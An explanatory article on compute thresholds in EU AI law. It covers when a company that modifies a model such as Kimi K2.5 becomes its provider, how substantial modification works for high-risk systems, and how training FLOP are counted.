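# Compute thresholds in AI law: when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

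## Training compute, legal thresholds and presumptions

A compute threshold is a number, set in a law or in official guidance on a law, that sorts AI models by how much computation was used to train them. The developer of a model above the threshold has extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union has such thresholds under its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The United States had one in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025. In the EU, the amount of computation a company uses to modify someone else's model also helps determine whether the company becomes the model's "provider", the party legally responsible for it.

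### A model with two makers

In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and trained it further on a large dataset made up mostly of code. Cursor then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and behavior that scores well becomes more likely.

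Cursor did not mention Moonshot when it launched Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi. After users found references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). By that figure, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot had. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same version of Kimi, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of its compute to additional training.

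Kimi K2.5 is an open model, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Cursor accessed it through a platform hosted by Fireworks AI. Moonshot called this arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. But a company can also download an open model, train it on its own data and sell the result without contacting the original developer.

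Responsibility for the modified model is hard to assign because Moonshot did not choose what Cursor taught it, and Cursor does not know what went into Kimi K2.5. The law firm Orrick observed in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the AI Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model, or what kind of change makes a new one. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, offered an answer based on compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

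### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, not the number performed per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform about 312 trillion operations per second, could perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

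Most developers spend the bulk of their compute on pre-training, the first training run, which uses a huge amount of data to give a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further, usually on far less data, to specialize it or change how it behaves. The boundary between the two is loose. For example, Cursor calls the first stage of its work "continued pretraining", although Moonshot had already finished pre-training the model.

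For the commonest kind of language model, a short formula gives a fair estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate cost of handling one token with one parameter: about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

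6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The same arithmetic works for fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies it to Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Assuming about 1,000 tokens per example, each example takes 2.43 × 10^15 FLOP. About 9,000 training steps with 16,000 examples each bring the total to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the compute Meta used for pre-training. The study calls the number of examples per step an educated guess. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before answering, it puts the share of compute used in later training at about 20%. Both figures are far below Cursor's three-quarters.

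The European Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so putting the full count into the formula would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but both are hard to know in time. *Recital 111*, on the AI Act Service Desk's site, is one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of the EU's AI Act. It states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, and it calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities."

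Compute has the advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts, since the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and have to be planned in advance. It is also a single number. The Commission points out that this number combines the size of a model with the amount of training data and is fairly easy for developers to estimate, whereas nobody could draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model "general-purpose".

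Compute has also tended to rise with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text, and models that predict text better tend to do better at other tasks. This makes compute hard to manipulate. A developer might arrange for a model to score badly on a benchmark without making it much less capable, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a worse model. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, can check compute without seeing a developer's data or designs. They also point out that a high threshold doesn't affect university groups and small firms, because training runs that large are too expensive for them. They estimate the chip cost at about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, assuming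 an optimistic rental price and excluding salaries.

### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, citing Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds. Compute correlates with a model's error in predicting text, that error correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

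Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold can reasonably oblige a developer to notify a regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. It can also justify a few precautions, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The evaluations, not the threshold, should determine which safeguards the model finally needs. Heim and Koessler compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of beginning a full risk assessment only after a contaminant has passed a set concentration. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, also argues that a threshold should be a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny.

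This is a good argument for a filter on new models. It is weaker for modified models, and Heim and Koessler did not intend it for them. They would count only pre-training compute, for three reasons. First, the scaling laws describe pre-training and give no empirical basis for adding fine-tuning to the total. Second, they considered fine-tuning too small to matter, since it usually took around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Third, developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so re-counting and re-testing every version would be extremely burdensome. The third reason still holds, but the second is now less convincing because Cursor's additional training used roughly 300% of the base model's compute.

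A year later, Heim co-authored the Joint Research Centre study. In it, Erben and colleagues reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, partly because developers were gaining more from later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. They still thought compute was the best proxy available and recommended using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That involves ranking whole models, which is a different task from judging how much someone has changed one.

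### The legal force of a number

Suppose a statute requires safety tests for "dangerous models", and the statute or a related document gives a figure of 10^25 FLOP. A company has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and believes it is harmless. The legal force of the figure determines whether this belief helps the company.

Lawmakers may make the number **part of a definition**, so that a dangerous model is one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The company's belief is then irrelevant, and only the count can be disputed. An authority enforcing the duty would ordinarily have to prove the count, and its case fails if nobody produces evidence of it. A company that trained its model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is outside the law, however alarming the model. The EU's Digital Services Act defines "very large" online platforms in much the same way, with a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in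 the Union.

A **conclusive presumption** requires courts to treat any model above 10^25 FLOP as dangerous. The authority must still prove the count, but once it has, the court will hear no evidence that the model is safe. The North Dakota Courts, in a note on their own evidence rules, describe conclusive presumptions as statements of substantive law rather than true presumptions, and for a company at 2 × 10^25 FLOP the outcome is the same as under a definition. A conclusive presumption differs from a definition when the count is too low or nobody can prove it. The presumption then doesn't arise, but the authority may still try to show by other evidence that the model is dangerous.

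A **rebuttable presumption** lets the company contest what the law infers from its compute count. The authority proves the count, which lawyers call the basic fact. The law then presumes that the model is dangerous, which is the presumed fact, unless the company brings evidence against it. Under the New Jersey rule in New Jersey Courts' *Article III. Presumptions*, a court must treat the presumed fact as established when nobody presents evidence tending to disprove it. Arizona law, for example, presumes a person dead after five years' absence, and anyone who disputes this must produce evidence that the person is alive. The EU's 10^25 FLOP line for its most heavily regulated models is a rebuttable presumption.

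The weakest of the four is the **indicative criterion**, a sign that an authority has said it will use. The EU's 10^23 FLOP line for general-purpose models is one, and so is its compute test for modifiers. Both come from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has nevertheless said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, while looking at each case individually. An indicative criterion does not shift the burden of proof, so in court the authority would still have to show that the model meets the legal test, with the compute figure as one piece of evidence. If nobody presents other evidence, the Commission will probably rely on that figure, and a court may or may not find it sufficient. The company in the example would still be wise to present its evidence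 early, because it has to deal with the Commission long before it reaches a court.

### Producing evidence and persuading

The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. A party with the burden of producing evidence must put forward enough of it for there to be something to decide. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision-maker, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

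American evidence rules do not govern the AI Act, but they explicitly distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuasion. Under the federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence to the party it works against, not the burden of persuasion. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* requires that party to produce enough evidence to permit reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. North Dakota goes further and requires the party to prove that the fact does not exist.

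Suppose the company submits benchmark results well below those of the leading models. The authority replies with an expert who thinks the benchmarks miss the abilities that matter, and the judge finds the two sides equally convincing. Under the federal rule, the company wins because it has produced its evidence and the authority has failed to persuade the judge. In North Dakota, the authority wins on the same number and evidence. Legal scholars have long disagreed about how much force a presumption should keep once the other side has produced counterevidence. Prakken and Sartor, in *More on Presumptions and Burdens of Proof*, describe one camp that thinks counterevidence nullifies the presumption and another that thinks this approach gives presumptions too little force.

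### Fixed numbers and open standards

A compute threshold is admittedly crude, but it is easier to apply than an open standard, a test in words that someone has to apply to the facts. The Commission's guidelines contain such a standard for modifiers, which is whether the change to a model leads to a "significant change" in its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This test addresses what matters directly, but to apply it, a company must test the model before and after the change, choose which tests to run, decide how large a difference is significant, and defend these choices to a regulator who might have chosen differently. Cursor could presumably afford that, but a five-person firm that fine-tunes an open model on its customers' emails probably could not, and it would find out only afterwards whether it had judged correctly. The Commission gave much the same reason for using compute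 to define general-purpose models: many companies have to check whether the rules apply to them, so the conditions should be simple to check.

With a fixed number, a company can know which side of the threshold it will fall on before it spends money on training. This matters to developers who plan several years ahead. Erben and colleagues imagine a provider that relies on a training technique that does not count towards the threshold, only for the regulator to change the definition between the start of training and the launch. But a fixed number also misclassifies some models, catching harmless ones if it is set too low and missing dangerous ones if it is set too high. A known threshold also encourages developers to find ways around it. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of compute gives developers a reason to favour designs that comply on paper but defeat the threshold's purpose.

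Rebuttable presumptions and indicative criteria are compromises between a fixed numerical threshold and an open standard. Regulators can settle ordinary cases by the number and apply the standard only to unusual ones. Who has to do the work in an unusual case depends on the direction of the error. If a harmless model is above the threshold, the company has to assemble evidence that the rules should not apply. If a dangerous model is below it, the developer has no reason to come forward, so the regulator has to find the model itself. EU lawmakers allowed for this by giving the Commission the power to designate such models individually.

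## Substantial modification of high-risk AI systems: a test without a compute figure

Under EU product law, a changed product is normally treated as new if its maker's original assessment no longer holds. This test has no numerical threshold. The AI Act applies a version of it, called "substantial modification", to high-risk AI systems.

An AI system is a finished product, such as a recruitment tool, and a model is a component inside it. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use.

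Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of recruitment tools do this themselves, without an outside body.

### The elements of Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change can be a substantial modification only if it comes after the provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the system in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it. Putting into service means supplying the system directly to its first user, or a company's first use of a system it built for itself. A developer can therefore rework a system before launch without triggering the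 rule.

A change also counts as a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. If two vendors retrained identical systems on identical data, only the one that had left retraining out of its assessment would risk a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice. A provider that covers many future changes does more work at the start but leaves less reassessment for itself and its customers later.

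Finally, the change must alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system or affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements. The intended purpose is comparatively easy to establish. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), it is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as evidenced by the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

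Compliance is harder to judge, because under the article a change only has to *affect* it. A system may still meet every requirement after a change that invalidates the old test results. The wording on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page is even looser. It includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Read literally, that would cover almost any software update.

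CERRE suggests narrower criteria, under which a change should significantly affect the system's performance, bias, robustness or interpretability, or add functions that bring new or greater risks. It worries that a very broad reading would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and they would presumably welcome a narrow reading. The worry is still reasonable, because a vendor that has to reassess its product every time it corrects a bias will probably make fewer corrections.

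The definition does not use training compute. It also contains no presumption, so an authority that considers a change substantial would ordinarily have to establish each element.

### A new assessment and a new provider

After a substantial modification, the law treats the system as new, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment. This applies even if the organization that modified the system only continues to use it in-house.

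Some systems continue to learn after launch, for example from user feedback. Under Article 43(4), the resulting changes are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, so a provider that retrains its system by hand every few months may have to rely instead on the general exception for changes it foresaw or planned.

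CERRE adds that the learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. That is hard to guarantee. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, points out that with deep learning nobody can in general predict how a model will change before seeing the new data. A provider can still set limits on the results, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, and test the system after every update.

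Article 25 determines who has to do all this. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, customer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market (Article 25(1)(a)).
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk (Article 25(1)(b)).
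- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)).

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also makes breaches of the duty punishable by fines. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider may not know that its responsibility for a customer's copy has ended.

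### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

Lawmakers took the idea from general product law. The Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, treats a modified product as new on three conditions, which CERRE quotes:

1. The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
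3. Somebody makes the product available or puts it into service.

A workshop that fits a much more powerful motor to a machine and then sells it would be a plain case.

The AI Act is stricter than the Blue Guide about changes of purpose. Under the Blue Guide, a new purpose makes a product new only if the hazard has changed or the risk has grown. Article 3(23) of the Act treats any unforeseen change of purpose as a substantial modification, even if the new use is safer. The Blue Guide doesn't require the modifier to repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. CERRE cites this limit as relevant to reassessments under the AI Act too.

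The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products, defines substantial modification in almost the same way in Article 3(30). A change made after the product is placed on the market is substantial if it affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Companies have much more help applying this definition. In July 2026 the European Commission issued final, non-binding guidance with 67 practical examples, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

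Whether a software update counts as a substantial modification depends on whether it changes the intended purpose, significantly alters the cybersecurity risk profile or affects compliance, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). CERRE describes an earlier draft that listed case-by-case factors, such as whether an update makes new attack scenarios possible or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. CERRE thinks the AI Act's guidelines could use this method but not the same thresholds, because the AI Act covers more than cybersecurity.

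A company that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, much as it becomes the provider under the AI Act. But according to Orrick, the modifier's obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act cover only the modified parts if the modification does not affect the cybersecurity of the product as a whole. Article 25 of the AI Act contains no such limit, so a retailer that alters one component of a recruitment tool could be responsible for the entire system.

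### A retailer changes its recruitment tool

CERRE tests the definition on a hypothetical case. A retailer buys a tool that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it for ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. Later, the retailer's HR department reconfigures the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion as well. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, a kind of data the vendor didn't use to train or validate the model. It also adds a feature that analyzes candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the job.

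CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, provided the vendor's assessment did not anticipate the changes. The tool was already in use, promotion is a different purpose from recruitment, and the new data and video feature may change the tool's accuracy and fairness. The retailer would become the provider under Article 25(1)(b) and have to carry out a conformity assessment itself.

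CERRE then varies the facts, and the answers become less certain.

**Wider use.** The retailer adds no data or functions and still screens only outside applicants, but it now uses the tool for every job it advertises, from cashier to finance director. The vendor assessed the tool only for entry-level jobs, so the use is unforeseen, and the purpose has arguably widened. CERRE thinks a move from one Annex III use to another can be assumed to be substantial, but considers expansion within a single use ambiguous. Article 3(23) also requires a change *to the system*, and the retailer has changed only how it uses the tool. The retailer could argue that it is using the tool outside its instructions, which is a different fault from modifying it. Either way, applicants for more senior jobs are at risk, because nobody has checked whether the tool can rank them.

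**Routine retraining.** The HR department periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose stays the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this retraining and the results stay within the limits it set, the retraining is not a substantial modification. Otherwise, the answer depends on how large a shift "affects" compliance, and the Act gives no figure. The retailer would have to test the tool on each group before and after retraining just to measure the shift.

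**Changed scoring weights.** The HR department uses the vendor's controls to adjust the weights for ranking candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code, training data and purpose stay the same. The vendor presumably foresaw that customers would use the controls, but it may not have assessed every setting. For example, giving heavy weight to unbroken employment could lower the ranking of applicants who had taken parental leave. A vendor could avoid most of this uncertainty by restricting the controls to the range it has tested.

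Suppose the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, so the change appears to affect compliance, perhaps even if accuracy improves. The vendor would probably have to assess the tool again unless it planned for such an upgrade in its first assessment. Responsibility does not move to anyone else, because the vendor is already the provider.

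The amount of training hardly matters in any of these cases. Changing the scoring weights takes no training compute, and the vendor can swap in another company's model without training anything. Retraining is the only case in which the retailer certainly trains a model, and it is the closest of the four to ordinary maintenance.

The test can also miss a change in risk that arises from how systems interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate on the ward. The vendor recalibrates the risk estimator under a change plan it declared in advance, so the recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system sets its alarm thresholds partly from those risk scores, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has modified it.

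A series of small updates raises a similar problem, since updates that are harmless individually may be harmful together. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodically reassessing whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to companies' compliance work.

### CERRE's case for neutral numbers

CERRE thinks numbers could make the legal test more predictable, but it does not want them to replace the test. Where feasible, it would support the test's criteria with technical proxies or quantitative thresholds, such as performance thresholds, provided these do not interfere with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favor one technical method over another.

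Training compute would not meet that condition well. CERRE lists four layers at which a change can alter a system's risks: the model, the surrounding system with its tools and prompts, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight. A compute figure measures only work on the model. A company could avoid a compute trigger by rewriting the system's instructions instead of fine-tuning the model, even if the effect on job applicants were the same. A limit on how far the error rate may rise for any group of applicants would cover both methods, but it would take more work to apply than a compute count.

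### Application dates and missing guidelines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules, along with Article 25, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I.

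Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside these rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The vendor can keep selling new copies of an old system as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full. The Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient. Orrick reports that substantially modifying a product from before that Act's rules apply creates no obligation to bring the whole product into compliance. Under the AI Act, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

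CERRE wrote in June 2026 that the Commission's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not published them, even in draft. It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May, but Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that these cover only classification, meaning whether a system is high-risk. With about a year left before the rules apply, vendors of recruitment tools therefore have no official answer to CERRE's cases.

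### Why the test does not fit general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no intended purpose of the kind Article 3(23) refers to. People use the same model to write software, draft letters and practice French, so a modifier who adapts it to one more task has not clearly changed its purpose. The model's provider also carries out no initial conformity assessment, so there is no document in which the provider could have foreseen a change, and no assessed baseline to compare the modified model with.

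Pacchiardi and colleagues call the element of affected compliance uninformative for general-purpose models, because it broadly concerns whether the changed model breaks the rules. A modifier instead needs to know whether it now has a new model for which it owes duties of its own.

Pacchiardi and colleagues found the idea of a foreseen change more useful to borrow. A developer could anticipate certain kinds and amounts of fine-tuning and take compliance measures that would still work afterwards. It would need a way to calculate the maximum change in the model's behavior that a given amount of fine-tuning could cause. They knew of no technique for this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon.

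Article 25 applies to high-risk products that companies build with general-purpose AI. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a chat system and writes a prompt template that makes it rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), although it has made no technical change to the chat system. The outcome is less clear if a company gives all its staff a general assistant and some HR employees use it to summarize CVs or compare candidates. Under the draft classification guidelines, as Mayer Brown describes them, pointing a person to relevant data could be merely preparatory, while a specific recommendation or evaluation would not be. Summaries may therefore escape the high-risk rules more easily than comparisons.

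The same draft would place more responsibility on the original provider. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system is high-risk from the start. Article 25(1)(c) would then not apply to a customer who uses the system for recruitment, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk.

All these provisions concern AI systems rather than models. A company that fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result for others to build on may have no particular use in mind. Article 25 does not determine whether that company has become the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines address this with a threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute, while Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's behavior has changed.

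## The EU's 10^23 FLOP line and its rules for counting compute

A company that modifies a model can become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modified model is general-purpose. Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other companies must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release. It doesn't specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range.

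Recital 98 of the Act is a little more specific. It says a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data through self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data, so nobody has to label it. In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office noted in a draft of the guidelines, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, that the recital does not specify how much data is large. The office proposed a single compute figure in place of separate thresholds for parameters and data.

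In paragraph 17 of the final guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- It can generate language, images from text or video from text.

Language can be text, including computer code, or speech. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities, but it considers image and video generators flexible enough to include.

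The provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the AI Office, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. A provider that releases its model free of charge under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. These duties can apply to quite small firms, because a 10^23 FLOP training run costs only about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's optimistic chip prices.

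### Why the figure rose tenfold

The April draft put the line at 10^22 FLOP. The AI Office had estimated the compute used to develop four unnamed models: three language models with 1 billion, 1.1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and an image generator with 1 billion. The estimates ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortyfold difference.

The European Commission later decided that some of these models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. It explained in a footnote that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several models below 10^23 FLOP purely for research. The final guidelines omit the two smallest runs and add six other models. The eight estimates now range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and seven are at or above the new line.

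Most of the difference comes from data. The 1.1-billion-parameter model in the draft was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model in the final list was trained on 36 trillion. A model with exactly one billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. Developers who sell small models often train them on that much text because small models are cheap to run afterwards. This reflects commercial practice in 2025 and doesn't show that models become general at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission describes the figure only as typical at the time of writing.

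The line also matches recital 98 only loosely. One language model on the final list has 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but is above the line because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The 3.8-billion-parameter model is below the line because its developer used only 3.3 trillion. That developer could reasonably expect the Commission to leave it alone. Still, 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards, and a court might give more weight to the recital than to the guidelines.

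Under the draft, the AI Office would have presumed, unless there was evidence to the contrary, that a text or image model above 10^22 FLOP was general-purpose and that one below it was not. The Commission also replaced this two-way presumption with a weaker indicative criterion.

### Exceptions on both sides of the line

The Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule" in its FAQ. Under the exceptions in paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it lacks generality or can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that doesn't meet it is still general-purpose if it has generality and can do a wide range of tasks.

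Most of the examples in the guidelines concern narrow models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech meets the criterion, because it generates text and its training used ten times the necessary compute. But if transcribing is all it does well, it is not a general-purpose model. The European Commission reaches the same result for models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged pictures or write songs. A song generator meets the criterion because sung lyrics count as speech.

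A chess program or weather model fails the second condition, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer therefore doesn't need the exception.

The final guidelines contain no example of a general-purpose model that fails the criterion, but the AI Office had included one in the draft. It was a model trained only on speech, with 10^23 FLOP, that performed about as well as text models on a similar range of tasks in benchmarks. The draft presumption covered only text and images, so it did not apply to this model, but the AI Office would have treated the model as general-purpose because of its benchmark results. The final criterion covers speech, so such a model would now need only slightly more compute to meet it.

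The Commission also dropped the example of a model trained only on code. The AI Office had suggested that the developer of such a model might rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. A developer can still make that argument under paragraph 20, but it has probably become harder to win because coding models now plan projects, search documentation and explain their work in ordinary language.

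ESM3, a model that generates proteins, is harder to classify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) gives its training compute as 10^24 FLOP and argues that the Commission could place it in the systemic-risk class, which is open only to general-purpose models. The criterion weighs against treating ESM3 as general-purpose, because a protein is neither text nor audio. Bringing it under the rules would require showing that its uses in protein research amount to a wide range of distinct tasks. The weather example suggests that the Commission would doubt that a model confined to one scientific field is general-purpose, though it has not ruled on ESM3.

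### Two counts of the same model

Whether a model is above the line also depends on which operations count. The European Commission has two definitions of training compute, in paragraph 115 of the adopted guidelines. (Paragraph numbers in the annex on counting are three higher in the version from July 2025.)

For ordinary general-purpose models, training compute is all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For systemic-risk purposes, developers must estimate *cumulative* training compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This wider count follows recital 111, which mentions pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces).

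The two totals can be far apart. Suppose a developer has an 8-billion-parameter model write 1 trillion tokens of practice problems, keeps the best tenth and trains another model of the same size on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six:

Writing: 2 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^11) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

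The ordinary count includes only the training. If the developer keeps the problems private, the systemic-risk count includes both training and generation and is more than four times as high. The Commission counts the discarded nine-tenths because the developer had to generate everything to select the best.

Under the wider count, a developer that merges or averages several models, or starts from existing parameters, also has to add the compute used to train them, even if someone else did the training. Composer 2's cumulative total would therefore include the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5.

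A developer cannot always tell in advance which definition applies, because the wider count helps determine whether the model is in the systemic-risk class. A start-up near 10^23 FLOP can usually ignore this problem, but a developer whose ordinary count is a few times 10^24 FLOP has to calculate both counts.

Reinforcement learning is harder to place, because the training software updates the model's parameters only after the model has produced its attempts at a task. The compute used to produce those attempts clearly belongs in the cumulative count, but the Commission does not specify in the annex whether it contributes "directly" to the updates and so belongs in the ordinary count as well. The answer could change the ordinary count substantially when a developer generates far more attempts than it trains the model on.

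### Estimating the total

Developers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the annex describes two. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

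The European Commission applies this to an image generator with 1 billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 hours of use on Nvidia A100 chips. That is N × L, once converted to seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilization:

(200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization. In the April draft, the AI Office assumed 56% for what appears to be the same model and got 1.2 × 10^23. Below about 46%, the model would fall under the 10^23 line.

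The second method starts from the model's architecture. The developer multiplies the number of training passes, each a prediction plus its correction, by the number of operations per pass. For some large dense language models this reduces to the 6 × P × D formula. For the language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens, it gives

6 × (6 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

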